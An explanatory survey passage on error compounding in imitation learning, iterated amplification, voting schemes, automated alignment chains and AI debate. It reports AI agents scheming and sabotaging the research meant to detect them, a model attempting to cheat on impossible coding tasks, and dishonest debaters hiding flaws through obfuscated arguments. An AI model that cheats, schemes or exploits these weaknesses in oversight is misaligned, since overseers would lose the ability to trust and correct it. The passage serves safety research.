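The demonstrations also have to be reliable. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for training the learner on feedback about its own outputs when the expert's feedback is noisy. It proves that, without a further condition, its guarantee must worsen as the horizon grows.

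### Why continuous actions are harder

A steering angle can take any value in a range. If the expert chose 10 degrees and the learner chooses 10.01, and every such difference counts as a mistake, the learner is wrong almost all the time. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this for a simple estimation problem, in which a learner can get within about 1/n of the right value after n examples but cannot be expected to match it exactly. With ε equal to 1, the quadratic bound is vacuous from the first step. The simulation lemma has the same difficulty with small differences between states.

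Measuring mistakes by distance makes ε small again, but later steps can then magnify the mistakes, even in a stable system. A system is open-loop stable if two runs that start in different states and receive the same commands converge. It is closed-loop stable under the expert if the runs converge when the expert chooses each command based on the current state. Simchowitz and colleagues assumed both kinds of stability and a smooth, deterministic expert, and constructed a family of tasks on which the training error can be small. For every learner of a common type, the execution error on at least one of these tasks grows like 1.05^H times the training error, up to a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

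The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In each, the state near the target consists of two numbers, x and y. With one choice of constants, the next x is

- 1.2x + 0.3y + the learner's action in system A,
- −0.95x + 0.3y + the learner's action in system B.

System A is stable without any action, because a large x soon changes y in a way that pushes x back. In both systems, the expert cancels the 0.3y, so a learner that copies the expert removes the push that kept system A stable. The learner must then add its own correction, a times x, but x is 0 throughout the relevant demonstrations, so they don't show what a should be. The first small error in x comes from another part of the task, which the learner cannot copy perfectly. Errors in x shrink only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2 in system A, and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system B, so no single value works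 for both. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, errors grow by 7.5 per cent per step in either system, or nearly 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

In a simulation of the hard system, the learner's errors during execution increased as training went on, while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random commands did better than any learned policy because the system is stable when left alone.

The theorem covers learners whose policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state and has the same amount of randomness everywhere. The construction fails against a learner that alternates between a = −1.2 and a = 0.95, because in each system one of the two values sets x to zero. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be open-loop unstable, the error can grow like 2^H, again up to a ceiling, for every method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations. The proof needs more state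 variables for longer tasks, but only 61 for 1,000 steps.

These theorems are compatible with the 2024 result. A learner that matches discrete actions exactly stays on the expert's route in most runs, so it rarely matters how the system would respond to an error. With continuous actions, the learner is almost always slightly off the route, and the demonstrations may not contain enough information to choose a safe correction. If the developer knew the true dynamics, they could consider only policies that keep the real system stable. The execution error would then stay below a fixed multiple of the training error, similar to the ceiling ε/(1 − L) for a chain of contractions. A condition on the learner can also limit the error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that, in a stable system, the error grows only linearly with H if the learner's action probabilities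 change gradually with the state.

### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially when the learner's feedback makes the system unstable, although control engineers usually advise against acting without feedback.

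Suppose a deviation shrinks by a tenth per step if left alone, but the learner mistakenly pushes it outwards by 30 per cent of its size. If the learner reacts at every step, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 each time, or about sixfold in ten steps. Suppose instead that the learner commits to ten actions at once. It wrongly predicts that the deviation will halve at every step, so its planned pushes also halve, from 30 per cent of the starting deviation to 15, then 7.5 and so on. The pushes soon become negligible, and the system's own stability shrinks the deviation to 61 per cent of its original size after ten steps. In this example, the deviation still grows slightly over a chunk of five steps but shrinks over a chunk of six.

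Zhang and colleagues prove that if the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most the training error times a constant that does not depend on H. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The theorem also assumes that the learner's chunks would be stable in some imagined version of the system, as the expected halving is in the example. Training does not automatically ensure this.

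In a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting a long sequence mattered less than carrying it out, as the theory suggests. The arm received target positions, and a fast low-level controller moved it there, which made the system approximately open-loop stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that lacks this stability, chunking made performance much worse. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) finds that the bounds on failure are tightest when the low-level controller is soft and heavily damped, and loosest when it is stiff and lightly damped.

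*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It shows that, for general smooth, deterministic dynamics, ordinary cloning errors can grow like 2^H over H steps, and that chunks of k actions reduce this to about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps and chunks of ten, the growth falls from about 10³⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still far too large for a useful guarantee. A policy that chooses one action at a time from an older observation achieves the same reduction, so the benefit may come from relying on earlier states.

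The guarantee that error won't grow exponentially therefore depends on the robot being stable between observations. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tests for this stability one state at a time. It adds an error of the policy's typical size to one action, replays the remaining actions unchanged, and measures how fast the original and perturbed runs separate or converge.

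### Adding noise to the demonstrations

When a system is not open-loop stable, the 2^H result rules out any remedy that leaves the demonstrations unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a small random disturbance to each of the expert's actions before the robot carries it out, but record the action the expert intended. The disturbances push the robot off course, so the recordings show how the expert brings it back. Random noise moves the robot furthest in the directions in which the system magnifies errors most, so the recordings give the learner the most information about correcting those errors.

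If half the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the total squared deviation is at most a constant times (H/σ²) times the training error, where σ is the size of the noise. This bound grows linearly in H even if the system is unstable without the expert. Doubling the noise cuts the bound to a quarter at the same training error, up to a limit set by how sharply the dynamics and the expert's responses curve. The theorem requires both to be smooth, which excludes some systems, and the expert must be able to stabilize the robot. The clean half is necessary because noisy runs drift away from the expert's normal route, and a learner trained only on noisy runs can have a permanent error.

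Noisy demonstrations did about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, although the expert never saw the learner's attempts. They were more reliable on a simulated humanoid. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones ruined the result. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be undesirable for robots that do very delicate work.

How fast the error bound grows depends on the available data and feedback as well as the number of steps. *Projected Distillation* (2026) gives a further example, in which a language model learns from corrected versions of its own answers. The bound grows linearly with the answer's length if each correction is the smallest that fixes the answer, but quadratically if each correction rewrites the whole answer, and the quadratic bound can exceed the largest possible loss. A safety argument that cites a learner's error rate should state whose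 states or answers the developers measured it on, because a learner with an error rate of 0.1 per cent on the expert's states can still fail at every one of 1,000 steps.

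## Iterated amplification and the repair of unreliable steps

A model that imitates an expert perfectly is still no better than the expert. Iterated amplification is a proposal for getting past that limit. The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out its main parts in 2016, and it works in rounds:

1. A person splits a hard question into parts, several copies of a weak but trusted model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers.
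2. A developer trains a new model to give the group's answer directly.
3. The new model replaces the old one, and the person uses copies of it to answer harder questions.

Suppose the first model can do what a careful assistant does in an hour. Ten copies together can do ten hours of work, and we train a second model to produce the result on its own. If every round goes this well, the fourth model can give answers that would take the assistant a thousand hours. Without the training step, each of those answers would require a thousand copies of the first model.

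People can check the first model thoroughly because it is weak. The argument for trusting each later model is that if copies of the previous model behave well, so does the group they form, and so does a model that imitates the group faithfully.

### Why reliability falls with each round

Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of acting badly, and one bad copy is enough to spoil the group's answer. By the union bound, a group of ten gives a bad answer with probability at most 10 per cent. The next model learns to imitate that group, so it may act badly 10 per cent of the time, and the bound for a group of ten such models is 1. Christiano pointed out that even an extremely small failure rate can grow to certainty within a few rounds. With ten copies per round, a bound that starts at one in a million reaches 1 after six rounds.

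The bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds because the amount of work does. One answer after six rounds represents a million answers by the original model, arranged in a tree of depth 6 and width 10. The union bound does not cause this growth, because even if the failures are independent, the probability of a bad answer is 63 per cent after six rounds and 99.995 per cent after seven.

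This growth assumes that one bad answer spoils the whole result. The assumption is reasonable for the case that worried Christiano, in which a copy turns against the group and misleads it. An ordinary mistake often does less harm. If nine out of ten bad answers have no effect on the result, a group of ten is no less reliable than a single copy.

Training adds failures too. If imitation adds a failure probability of at most δ per round, the bound follows the basic recurrence with L = 10:

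p(k+1) ≤ 10·p(k) + δ

Even if the first model never fails, a δ of one in a million makes this bound vacuous in the seventh round.

### Repairing the loss by voting

Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several agents that usually behave well into a system that misbehaves less often. In the simplest version, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

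Let ε be the probability that an agent is bad. At least two of the three are bad with probability at most 3ε². Exactly one is bad with probability of about 3ε, and the outcome then depends on the two good agents. If w is the probability that the bad proposal wins against them, the system fails with probability of roughly

3εw + 3ε²

If the good agents cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, w is 1/3 and the vote does not reduce the error. If they can always tell them apart, w is 0 and only the 3ε² term remains.

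A perfect vote can make up for the reliability lost in amplification if the agents are reliable enough to begin with. A group of ten copies fails with probability at most 10ε. A perfect vote among three such groups fails with probability at most 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/300. The table shows how this bound changes from one starting value below 1/300 and one above it.

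| Round | Start at 0.001 | Start at 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0048 |
| 2 | 0.000027 | 0.0069 |
| 3 | 0.0000002 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.062 |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁹ | above 1 |

Imitation errors limit how low the failure rate can go. If training adds an imitation error of δ in each round, the bound becomes 300ε² + δ. For δ = 0.0001, the bound settles at about 0.000103. If δ is above 1/1,200, the bound grows until it is vacuous, however reliable the first model was.

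Real votes will not be perfect. If a single bad proposal wins one time in ten, a vote cuts a small failure rate only to about 30 per cent of its previous value, which is not enough to undo a tenfold increase. Two successive votes, using nine groups, would cut it to about 9 per cent. But agents that spend time discussing and judging proposals have less time for the question itself, so voting may make the system less capable.

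Christiano expressed the trade-off as a condition. Suppose amplification adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its failure rate by R′, while a vote subtracts Δ from its capability and divides its failure rate by R. Capability and reliability can then both rise over time if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R

Amplification must add more capability for each tenfold loss of reliability than is lost in restoring that reliability. If amplification makes failures ten times as likely and a vote removes 70 per cent of them, each vote can reduce capability by at most 52 per cent of what one round of amplification adds. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that some procedure would meet this condition.

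### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

John von Neumann studied a similar problem in 1952. A logic gate receives a few inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. Von Neumann asked whether a large circuit can still compute correctly if every gate gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others.

*On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) describes von Neumann's solution, which alternates levels of gates that compute with levels that correct errors. The circuit computes each value three times, and a majority gate outputs whichever value appears at least twice. The majority gates are as unreliable as the other gates. Von Neumann showed that the method works if ε is below 0.0073.

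Suppose each of a majority gate's three inputs is wrong with probability a, independently. At least two are wrong with probability m = 3a² − 2a³. Because the gate itself can also err, its output is wrong with probability

(1 − ε)m + ε(1 − m)

If ε is 0.01 and each input is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the output is wrong 3.7 per cent of the time. Further levels of voting can lower this only to about 1.03 per cent, because the last gate can always fail. If ε is 0.2, the same inputs give an output that is wrong 22 per cent of the time, so the vote increases the error rate. Once ε reaches 1/6, the output is always less reliable than the inputs, unless the inputs are no better than coin tosses.

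This made von Neumann suspect that no design with three-input gates could tolerate noise of 1/6 or more. Hajek and Weller proved it in 1991 for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. They also proved that formulas can compute reliably at any noise level below 1/6, meaning that the output is correct with some fixed probability above one half, however large the formula. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs. The limit rises to 23.3 per cent for five inputs and 27.1 per cent for seven.

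Von Neumann's own limit is much lower than 1/6 because his majority gates have to reverse the increase in error from the computing gates. A computing gate with three inputs can triple the error rate before adding its own error. For this design, the calculation that gave 1/1,200 for groups of ten gives 1/144, or 0.0069, close to his limit of 0.0073.

These results show that a computation can be far more reliable than a chain of its parts, even if the parts that correct errors also fail. However, a gate has only one correct output, its noise does not depend on its inputs, and it cannot make other gates fail. AI models may differ from gates in all these ways.

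### What voting takes for granted

Christiano discussed several of these differences, including independence. In his calculation, three agents are drawn independently from a population in which a small share are bad. Copies of one trained network have identical weights, so their answers to the same question differ only because of random choices during generation. If a mistake comes from the weights, all three copies are likely to make it.

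The agents also need to recognize good answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the 100 at random. A hundred copies will rarely produce a clear majority for any answer. If copies with good answers cannot recognize other good answers, nothing distinguishes the bad one, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent.

Long projects make agreement harder. Three copies may each have a sensible plan for a piece of software, but choosing the first step of one plan commits the group to that plan. If the copy that made the plan later fails, the other two may not know how to continue. The copies would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry out.

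A third assumption is that the agents have roughly equal abilities. In a discussion between two people and a hostile superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably get its way. Even with a smaller advantage, a bad agent that can't win with its own proposal may still tip the vote towards whichever of the other two proposals has a flaw that the good agents can't foresee. The chance that at least one of three agents is bad is up to 3ε, so a vote can be riskier than trusting a single agent.

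A group can behave badly even if every agent in it is good. One copy might answer the subquestion "What does the user want?" with a slightly wrong description, and another might then work out the most effective way to achieve what is described. Each does its job honestly, but together they pursue the wrong goal. Voting on each answer separately might not reveal this.

### Questions on which every copy fails

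Voting helps if failures occur at random, but some failures depend on the question. If each copy has a 70 per cent chance of failing on a particular question, a majority vote among three copies fails 78 per cent of the time. If every copy always fails on the question, adding copies makes no difference.

Such questions can be so rare that the average failure rate is very low. Suppose a model always fails on one question in a million and never on any other. Voting leaves its failure rate unchanged. If each answer depends on ten subquestions that carry the same risk, the bound again grows tenfold per round and reaches 1 after six rounds.

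An attacker can also search for questions that make the system fail. A clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the group would probably persuade ten. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for the task of making such inputs harder to find. He proposed measuring security by the number of random questions someone would have to try before finding one that causes a failure. He felt fairly safe in assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no successful attack on a careful overseer, but he did not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

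Christiano's proposed method, meta-execution, breaks up the input so that no copy of the model sees all of it. Suppose a certain phrase makes the model fail. One copy sees a single word of the message, another handles a description of how two parts relate, and none reads the phrase. An attacker would then have to write a message that leads the copies to produce the phrase themselves. Christiano hoped that repeating the process would make the simplest successful attack more and more complex.

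This works only if the pieces are simpler than the simplest attack on a single copy. In Christiano's rough calculation, splitting a question into 16 subquestions makes it simpler if nobody who sees one subquestion could guess the original with probability above 1/32. Some tasks do not divide well. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly, and a feeling for a language may not break down into steps at all. Christiano later added that meta-execution could not work on its own, although he still considered the general approach plausible.

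### A million steps without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake using a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini.

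The MAKER system uses a fresh call to the model for every move. The call receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next call.

Let p be the probability that a call gives the correct answer, and k the required lead. In the worst case all the wrong answers agree with each other, and the correct answer wins with probability

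1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each call is right with probability p = 0.999 and the required lead is k = 3 votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, and the whole task succeeds with a probability of 99.9 per cent. Without voting, that probability would be below 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if calls were wrong 10 per cent of the time, a lead of eight votes would give a success rate above 95 per cent, assuming independent errors.

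The steps have to be small for voting to work. If each call made many moves, two correct votes would have to match on all of them. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. With one move per call, they find that it grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

Errors were not completely independent. Before the full run, the researchers tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. That rules out a strong correlation, which would have produced several such steps. But at an error rate near 1 in 1,000, independence predicts only 0.01 of them, so the test could easily have missed a few unusually difficult steps. In the full run, independence predicted at most one or two steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. The actual number was much higher when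 MAKER accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER reduced these shared errors by discarding suspicious answers instead of repairing them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, and incorrect formatting was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding such answers barely changed the average error rate, but it removed some cases where several votes were wrong together. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the question between votes or using different models could reduce the correlation further.

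The task was unusually well suited to voting. Each step had exactly one correct answer, so the program could compare votes without evaluating them. The researchers supplied the strategy, the steps were all similar, and the current position contained all the information needed for the next call. The researchers also knew the solution, so they could measure p in advance. Research on AI safety rarely has any of these advantages.

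A more general version is closer to iterated amplification. Some calls divide a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposed divisions, and the system repeats this until the pieces are small enough to solve. Early tests on multiplying large numbers were promising, but a computer can also check the answers to those problems.

### When each generation of AI aligns the next

AI agents can already do some of the research needed to make other models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents worked on ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks or automated tests can measure. According to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

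In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan to extend this work to ever more capable systems. Agent 0 helps researchers gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Developers then deploy Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on, so each assessment relies on the one before it.

In his essay *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues that AI systems will soon build their own successors, and warns that small errors would compound. In his example, an alignment technique that is 99.9 per cent accurate falls to about 95 per cent accuracy after 50 generations and 60 per cent after 500. These figures are 0.999⁵⁰ and 0.999⁵⁰⁰, the probabilities that 50 and 500 independent steps all succeed.

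The calculation assumes that a failure is permanent. If researchers instead have a 10 per cent chance of noticing and repairing a failure at each new generation, the probability that any given generation is aligned never falls below 99 per cent. A failure rate that falls quickly would also avoid the problem, although Clark writes that the technique has to be "100% accurate". If the rate starts at 0.1 per cent and halves with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 0.2 per cent.

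The formula can also be too optimistic. If each generation is twice as likely to fail as the last, again starting at 0.1 per cent, the union bound reaches 1 after ten generations. Failure rates could rise like this if the difficulty of assessing the systems grows faster than the assessors' ability.

Whether repair is realistic depends on the kind of failure. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a safe way to do this, because an overly optimistic assessment can lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. A scheming agent could also sabotage the research meant to detect it. For such failures, Clark's assumption that nothing is ever repaired may be nearly correct.

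Bowkis and colleagues, who include Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, argue that related models tend to make related mistakes, so people may overestimate how much the evidence proves. This is their main concern, and it applies even if no agent schemes. In their example, an agent writes ten papers, each of which suggests that its successor is safe. If each paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 5 per cent.

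Steps that always fail together carry no more risk than a single step, so a chain of closely related systems may be safer than Clark's formula implies. But a vote among those systems would not correct their errors, since they would all be wrong at the same time. The estimated failure rate might also be wrong if the systems that produced it all miss the same errors.

Errors can be correlated because of shared weights and training data, but also because human reviewers share biases and researchers use the same methods. Training on human approval also removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Checking pairs of papers for shared assumptions will not find every dependency, because three results can be dependent even when each pair is independent. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and notes whether they match, any two of the three results are independent,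 but any two also determine the third.

Pfau argues in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that human science is trustworthy because different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other's work. Research by one model, or by a few closely related models, loses much of this protection. Pfau adds that even in a routine coding task, a model makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. MAKER could vote on every move because the moves were separate, but nobody can isolate and check all of these judgements.

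Voting also has little effect when individual failures are common. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks. If three copies did so independently, a majority would still try to cheat 43 per cent of the time. These tasks are deliberately extreme, so the figure does not estimate how often research agents fail. It does illustrate why a safety argument needs the failure rate on the hardest steps as well as the average.

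There is no strong evidence yet on how closely research agents' errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on problems that only experts can judge, or on finished research too recent to be in the models' training data. Developers could then count how often several models make the same mistake, as Meyerson and colleagues did with the first two votes. A random sample of 10,000 problems would almost certainly reveal a shared failure that affects one problem in 1,000, but would have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing one that affects one in a million. Six rounds of tenfold growth can raise that smaller rate to 100 per cent.

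## Why a hidden flaw gets harder to find as a debate goes deeper

AI debate gives an opponent the job of searching the tree of answers for a bad one, which nobody has in iterated amplification. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

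In the recursive form of the game, Alice supports her claim with several subclaims. Bob challenges one, Alice supports that one with further subclaims, and they continue until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice has written a large change to a program. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes the step that calls a library. She cites the library's documentation, and he replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

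If every claim rests on q subclaims and the argument has d levels, there are q^d claims at the bottom. A debate follows a single path down, so with q = 10 and d = 5 the judge examines only one of the 100,000 bottom claims. Alice has to be able to defend all of them, because one exposed falsehood loses the game. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

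### The 2018 result and its assumption

To study the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can check an answer only if the answer comes with a short proof. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly for a polynomial number of steps, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

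For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Doubling the range adds only one round.

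Bob, however, has to know which half is wrong. For numbers below one million, he can find out by counting. For all numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the debate would take only 300 rounds, but the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10⁴⁵ steps. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob finds the flaw at every level and a deeper debate doesn't make it harder to find. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

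### Debates between people

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people acted as both debaters and judges. Two debaters who understood a physics question argued in front of a judge who did not. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. In one question, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes.

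Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. The researchers therefore introduced rules similar to those of the recursive game. Each side made two to four short claims, the other side objected, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. Debaters could still exploit vague wording by deciding later what they had meant. To prevent this, a debater could question a copy of the opponent that had not seen the later rounds and show the judge any contradiction. In debates between people, a teammate could stand in for the copy.

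One tactic still worked after all these changes. Barnes and Christiano named it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater builds a long argument with only a few flawed steps, and neither side knows which steps are flawed. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Alice can build such an argument with elementary logic. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that neither side can settle. She asserts A, and she asserts "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true because its condition is false. Alice can split each assertion again in the same way. After ten levels there are 1,024 statements, exactly one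 of which is false, and Bob has no reason to suspect any of them more than the others.

In a real debate the subclaims also have to sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. The judge cannot simply reject long arguments, because honest arguments on the same questions already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. The two sides' probabilities for a final claim differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater.

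An expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an argument is suspicious, but a layperson cannot check that intuition. The researchers had not systematically shown these arguments to other experts, so it is uncertain how often experts would miss the flaw.

### A number with a hidden factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody has published its factors, yet anyone can quickly confirm that it is not prime. One simple test is to divide 2^(N−1) by N, which leaves a remainder of 1 if N is an odd prime. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which is related but more reliable, takes less than a second for RSA-2048.

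Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that a number N of this kind is prime. If N is the product of two different primes, the smaller one is below √N. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. Bob knows this, but if he could pick out the false claim at every level, he could factor N, so he has to guess. If Alice sizes the ranges so that the factor is equally likely to be in each, he is right one time in ten. If he guesses wrong, the debate continues inside a range where Alice's claim is true, and Bob can no longer win.

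A challenger who guesses at every level therefore finds a single flaw with probability

1/q^d

With q = 10 and d = 5, this is 1 in 100,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the challenger needs about q^d debates on average to catch one lie. At ten minutes per debate, 100,000 debates would take a judge roughly nine working years. A thousand debates would have only a 1 per cent chance of exposing Alice even once. Training would also do little to discourage her, because this kind of lie makes her lose only one game in 100,000.

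If N has ten digits, five levels are enough to reach single numbers, and Bob does not need to guess because a computer can quickly try all 100,000 candidates. For RSA-2048, the debate would need about 300 levels, and a challenger who guesses would succeed about once in 10³⁰⁸ attempts. Rearranging the argument does not help, because the probability depends only on the number of final claims. Seventeen levels of two subclaims each give 131,072 final claims, so the chance of guessing correctly is slightly lower than with five levels of ten.

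Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so his failure to find a factor proves little, while his proof that N is not prime is short and easy to check. The physics arguments had no such visible difference between the honest and dishonest sides.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores another defence. Bob multiplies two secret primes and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy claims to know that there is none, Bob can reveal the factor and show that the copy was bluffing. This works only if Bob can create problems that look just like the disputed ones but whose solutions he knows. The article describes a problem based on a cryptographic hash function for which nobody can do this efficiently.

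### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) abandons the recursion. Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob no longer has to guess, because he can check every step himself. If the argument has 100,000 steps, he makes up to 100,000 checks and the judge makes one.

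The method is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computation. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T·log T, only slightly faster than the argument's length. A dishonest opponent gains nothing from unlimited computing power. In the factoring example, Alice would have to rule out about 10³⁰⁸ candidates in writing, which is impossible. Bob can prove that RSA-2048 is not prime with a few thousand multiplications.

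The drawback is that the argument is long, because a person must be able to judge every step. Suppose an AI reaches an answer in 1,000 steps using shortcuts it learned in training, and justifying each shortcut to a person takes another 1,000 steps. The full argument has a million steps. A two-level debate would need only 2,000, because Alice could write out her own 1,000 steps and then expand the one that Bob disputes. But Bob may know that some shortcut failed without knowing which one, so he would again have to guess which step to dispute.

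Debaters need time proportional to q^d for an argument with q^d final claims, even though the judge answers only one question. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider this infeasible in most cases and instead rely on arguments in which no single subclaim matters much.

### When human judgments are uncertain

Some steps depend on human judgment, and people disagree. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to exclude every study with a clear methodological flaw. If three quarters of raters would see such a flaw in a study, the correct entry for that step is a probability of 0.75.

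Irving and colleagues had already noticed that their halving method fails for processes that are partly random. A dishonest debater, Alice, could choose the random outcomes herself so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

In the doubly-efficient protocol, Alice no longer makes that choice. She states a probability for each judgment. She and Bob then each pick a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, add the two, and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result, which is uniformly random if at least one of them picked at random, determines whether the study counts as flawed. If Bob thinks Alice has misstated a probability, he stops the debate. Human raters then answer that one question many times, and Alice wins if their answers are close enough to the probability she stated.

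Small misstatements can pass this check and add up. Suppose a procedure approves a plan only if 100 separate judgments are all "yes", and each is "yes" with probability 0.99. The plan should be approved with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If Alice states every probability as 1, approval is certain, although each of her figures is off by only one percentage point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how strongly the result may depend on the judgments. Let M be the procedure, x its input and O the source of human judgments, which answers each question z with 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for any other source O′,

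supₓ |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

M^O(x) is the procedure's answer when O supplies the judgments, and "sup" means the largest difference over all inputs x or all questions z. If each judgment's probability changes by at most 0.01, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than 0.01·K. This condition is like a Lipschitz bound for a neural network, with probabilities in place of pixel values.

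In the example with 100 judgments, changing each judgment by one percentage point moved the result by 63 points, so K must be above 63. If each judgment has a true probability of 0.9999, K is about 10 for ten judgments, 100 for a hundred and 950 for a thousand. In general, K can grow in proportion to the number of steps, but no faster. It can also stay small. If the procedure follows the majority of 101 judgments, each "yes" with probability 0.9, K is only about 2, because small changes in the probabilities almost never overturn the majority.

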